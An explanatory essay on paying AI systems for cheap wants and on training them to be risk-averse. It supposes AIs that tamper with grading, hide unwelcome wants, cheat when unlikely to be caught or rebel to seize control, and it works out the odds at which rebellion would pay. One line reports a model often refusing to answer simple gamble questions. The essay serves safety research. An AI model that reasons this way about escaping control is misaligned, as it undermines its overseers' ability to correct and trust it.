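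Whether an AI's want for status can be satisfied for good depends largely on what it wants to be first at. If it wants to own the grandest data center, a rival can always build a grander one. But an AI that wants to have built the first gold-plated data center in history will be satisfied once it has done so, because nobody else can then be first.

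## Whether an AI's wants can be kept cheap to satisfy

If an AI wanted only to have built the first gold-plated data center in history, its developers could satisfy it by buying the gold. Alex Mallen generalizes this idea in a March 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Mallen thinks developers should consider giving an AI nearly everything it wants that they can grant cheaply, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control and what they give it doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious.

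Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal to avoid starving, but hunger is compatible with being a good person, and stable societies let people eat without stealing. Similarly, an AI that wants high scores becomes dangerous if the best way to get them is to tamper with the grading.

By the same analogy, satisfying an AI's wants could also backfire, just as feeding people who fundamentally oppose their government gives them more time and energy to organize a rebellion. But hunger keeps a dog obedient only while its trainer controls the food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby, a fed dog is more helpful than a hungry one. Mallen thinks AI safety research is like this, because developers often can't tell whether the work is good. An AI that already had its reward might concentrate on the research instead of on making it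 look good.

### Finding the right payment

Mallen's procedure has five steps:

1. Take a task the AI might do in ordinary use, and choose a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for when it misbehaves.
2. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, S, and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise. S can come with a small bonus for good work.
3. Adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent.
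4. Repeat this with other tasks, since the right payment for a chat may be wrong for a coding job.
5. In ordinary use, pay S for as long as the AI appears to cooperate.

Suppose the AI values the cheap thing it wants most at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0. Then S is worth 0.99, and an AI that fully trusts its developers would rebel to get the cheap thing only if it were more than 99% sure of success. If it thinks they are 90% likely to provide S, the threshold falls to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

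A want for high scores is no longer easy to satisfy if the AI wants them as a way to shape the model that does the company's most important work, because it is then really a want for influence. Some wants are also hard to test with repeated offers. If an AI wants its developers to store its weights permanently, they can't honestly offer this again and again, because they will either store the weights or not.

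### Two questions about the Stamp Act

Mallen tried a version of this twice on Claude Opus 4.6. Each time, Mallen pasted in a draft of the proposal, asked about the Stamp Act's role in the American Revolution, and offered the model a choice between a $50 donation to a charity it picked, plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

In the first trial, Claude chose the donation and named the Against Malaria Foundation, but said it wasn't confident that it had stable preferences. In the second, it declined to choose, saying that picking a charity would just be "pattern-matching" on what a helpful AI would say.

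These trials show very little about what Claude wants. Mallen admits setting up the first one wrongly. The cheap thing could cost at most $50, so the certain donation was at least as good as the gamble. The second trial raised the limit to $60, so the gamble was worth up to $54 on average. But the chance was still 90%, not 99%, and Mallen never varied the donation to find the point where Claude was indifferent. A helpful assistant might also give money to charity whatever else it wanted.

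Claude's denials are hard to interpret too. A summary of its reasoning in the second trial included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", which suggested to Mallen that Claude saw such wants as unwelcome. If so, a model that did have them might hide them. Mallen would rather rely on what models choose in real work, with developers visibly keeping their promises even during experiments.

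### Where payment stops working

Paying for an AI's cheap wants does nothing to satisfy its ambitious ones. Mallen gives the example of an AI that is 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once developers have paid for the cheap wants, ambition is almost all that is left to motivate it, but it could still lose those payments. If the cheap wants are worth 0.9 to it and the ambitious one 0.1, it would risk the payments to satisfy its ambition as well only if the chance of failure were below 10%. An AI with only the ambitious want might try at almost any odds. Paying would therefore make the AI more cautious but leave it freer to think about power, and it isn't obvious that this is a good trade.

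The AI also has to believe the offer. Developers control nearly everything it sees, so it may suspect that they are testing it or have planted its beliefs about past payments. It may also expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its trust.

Even complete trust isn't enough if the AI is almost certain it could take control. Mallen doubts that a wildly superintelligent AI would stay content under human control unless it mostly shared its developers' aims. A weaker AI might rebel because it overestimates its chances. The lottery in step 2 might not reveal this, since the AI is told the odds and doesn't have to estimate them.

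Commenters on Mallen's draft disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would work as hard. An AI that keeps fixing its code after ten failed tests because it wants a high score might give up sooner if it already had the score. Mallen replies that an AI that slacks off probably isn't pursuing the score single-mindedly enough to seize power for it. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AI that puts little effort into its tasks could still work hard toward another goal.

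Developers could train the satisfied AI to work harder, but this might cause what Mallen calls "hedonic adaptation", in which cheap payments no longer satisfy it. To try hard, the AI may have to care a lot about the bonus for good work, and so relatively less about losing S. If getting caught would lose it 50 times as much as successful cheating would gain, it cheats only when the chance of getting caught is below about 2%. If training makes the loss and the gain equally important, it cheats whenever that chance is below 50%. Developers could then look for a new S, but there might no longer be a cheap one. In Rayo and Becker's model, evolution gives the forager feelings that reset because resetting is useful, whereas developers would be accidentally teaching the AI to adapt.

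### Paying in gold

An AI that liked gold for its own sake could be fairly cheap to satisfy. A company that spends billions on data centers could afford $5 million to gild one of them. But if the company ran a million copies of the AI and each wanted its own gilded building, gilding them all would cost $5 trillion. A want for approval would be cheaper to satisfy, because honest praise costs almost nothing and any number of AIs can deserve it.

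Superiority is different because developers can't grant it to everyone. If ten AIs each want the grandest data center, their chances of having it can't add up to more than 100%. Developers could therefore promise a 99% chance to at most one of them, and an equal lottery would give each only 10%. They could hold separate contests, so that one AI has the grandest building in Ohio and another the grandest in Texas, but this works only if each AI compares itself just with others in its state. They could also compensate the losers with something else, such as computing time, if the losers want that enough. Falsely telling every AI that it had won would take the fewest resources, but the proposal depends on AIs being able to believe their developers.

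A want that resets has to be satisfied again, which isn't always a problem. Hunger comes back every day, but the same meal is enough each time. An AI that was content with $1 a day would cost $365 a year. But if another AI was content only with 10% more than last time, a payment that began at $1 would reach about $13,800 after 100 raises and $190 million after 200. Both AIs might accept the first dollar, so developers would have to repeat the offer many times to tell them apart.

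### Making an AI easier to please

Developers could also try to shape the wants themselves, for example with a set point like the one in Keramati and Gutkin's model. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose another way, which is to train AIs to value each extra dollar or chip less than the one before. Such an AI would rather have $40 for certain than a 50% chance of $100.

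Their main example is an AI that values wealth of *w* dollars, including expected future payments, at

*u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

No amount of money is worth more than 1 to this AI. Suppose it has a 50% chance of seizing vast wealth by rebelling and would end up with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth about 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it for cooperating, a promise of $394 is just enough to make cooperating the better choice, because $394 is worth about 0.98 to it and 0.51 × 0.98 is slightly more than 0.5. At the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98% of everything it could seize.

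More generally, if *p* is the chance of payment and *s* is the chance that rebellion succeeds, the smallest sufficient payment is 100 × ln(*p*/(*p* − *s*)) dollars. The table rounds this amount up to the next whole dollar.

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | $71 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 99% | 98.9% | $690 |
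| 99% | 99.5% | No amount is enough |

So this proposal also stops working once an AI thinks it is more likely to succeed in taking over than to be paid. Until then, the proposal costs very little. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is worth the same to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more, partly because developers may have misjudged the AI and partly because the AI may deserve more. They would also pay every copy, since one copy may not care what another receives.

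An AI that is too averse to risk might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. But the exact degree of risk aversion matters less than you might expect. Making the 0.01 in the formula 10,000 times smaller raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superhuman work.

Under this formula, an AI accepts the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million, so it doesn't get bolder as it gets richer. People generally don't behave this way. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the AI will keep these values through further training.

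Paying AIs in points would cost nothing, but Thornley and MacAskill worry that an AI might be cautious about points and still want as many paperclips as possible. Money is harder to separate from an AI's other wants because it can buy so many things. If an AI knows that each dollar buys one paperclip and values every paperclip equally, it has no good reason to be cautious with dollars. Thornley and MacAskill therefore conjecture that training it to be cautious with dollars would also change how it values paperclips. They accept that AIs that don't care about resources at all might be better, but they expect training to produce some interest in resources anyway.

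The conjecture is less reassuring about an AI that wants to outrank others. It might turn down small gambles during training, when no rival's position is at stake, and still bet everything when a rival pulls ahead. Developers would need to include gambles in training that could move the AI past a rival.

If the AI applied the formula to its lead over a rival instead of to its own wealth, it would care far more about not falling behind than about pulling further ahead, because a lead is never worth more than 1, while being $500 behind is worth about −147. Thornley and MacAskill discuss a similar problem with an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. That AI would give up an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

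### Whether models learn to be cautious

Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they can't safely let it practice on real chances to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to be risk-averse when the stakes were low, then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. The model chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after the most successful kinds of training. That is a large change, but an AI that turned down 70% of its chances to rebel would soon take one. Zhang and colleagues agree that the method isn't yet reliable enough to be a failsafe.

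In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models caution as part of their character. They wrote character descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and showed them to one copy of each model. They then trained a second copy, which couldn't see the description, to respond as the first would to a wide range of open-ended situations.

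Two Gemma models roughly matched the copies that could see the description, while two Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in one test of whether it would accept good bets.

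This training hardly changed the models' stated interest in wealth, so it may do more to make an AI careful about how it gets gold than to make it want less gold. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. This could be an unwelcome side effect, but it might also make them easier to satisfy, since an AI that cares only about the near future has less reason to hoard.

Without special training, newer models are mostly becoming less cautious in simple gambles. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number for certain. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and about 7.6 certain tokens. For GPT-5.6 the figure was about 9.5, which on the paper's scale means that GPT-5.6 compared the average payouts. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused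 to answer. Most models became more cautious when the tokens determined something else, such as computing power for the model or money for a person.

Several recent models were also more cautious with large sums. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued a gamble with equal chances of $5 million and $15 million at roughly $8.5 million. An agent whose utility follows the logarithm of its winnings would value it at $8.66 million, while the AI in Thornley and MacAskill's main example would value it at about $5,000,069. So in this gamble the models resemble the logarithmic agent, whose utility has no ceiling, much more than the AI that 10 cents a day would satisfy. But one hypothetical gamble can't reveal a whole utility function, and Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to separate a dislike of risk from having little use for more money.

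### Stopping at good enough

An older idea is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts anything good enough instead of looking for the best. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) defines it as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the target is 9, the satisficer can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

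Armstrong argues that this satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer, an agent that always chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. A maximizer will do at least as well by the satisficer's own measure. If the satisficer can change itself more easily than it can work out a detailed plan, becoming a maximizer is a convenient way to reach its target. It doesn't have to prefer this to other ways, but it has no reason to reject it.

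A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. The satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so its expected total is only 8.5. If it becomes a maximizer before the toss, it will hold out for the 10, which raises the expected total to 9.

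This problem disappears if the agent places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, because it then has no reason to hold out for ten. It would also refuse to swap nine paperclips for a one-in-10^100 chance of 10^101. That gamble yields 10 paperclips on average, which would satisfy Armstrong's satisficer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility. That is true, but for an AI that likes gold, a limit on how much gold it values is still safer than a target for how much it expects to get. Neither would stop it from recounting its gold or building another AI to fetch it.

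A satisficer also has no preference between a modest plan and a conquest if both reach its target. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer addresses this by taking a range of ordinary actions, such as the designs human architects might submit for a data center, ranking them by its own preferences, and picking at random from, say, the top 10%. This makes any design at most ten times as likely as it was among the architects. A maximizer that loved gold would cover every building in it. If one architect in 10,000 would do that, a quantilizer with the same taste would do it at most once in 1,000 buildings on average.

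The quantilizer may be less useful, because it can't choose a brilliant design that no architect would submit. Over 1,000 buildings, the chance that it covers at least one in gold could also be as high as 63%, and the same arithmetic applies to rare plans that are much more dangerous than gilding. Its preference for gold is also as strong as before, so if anyone removed the random choice, it would gild every building.
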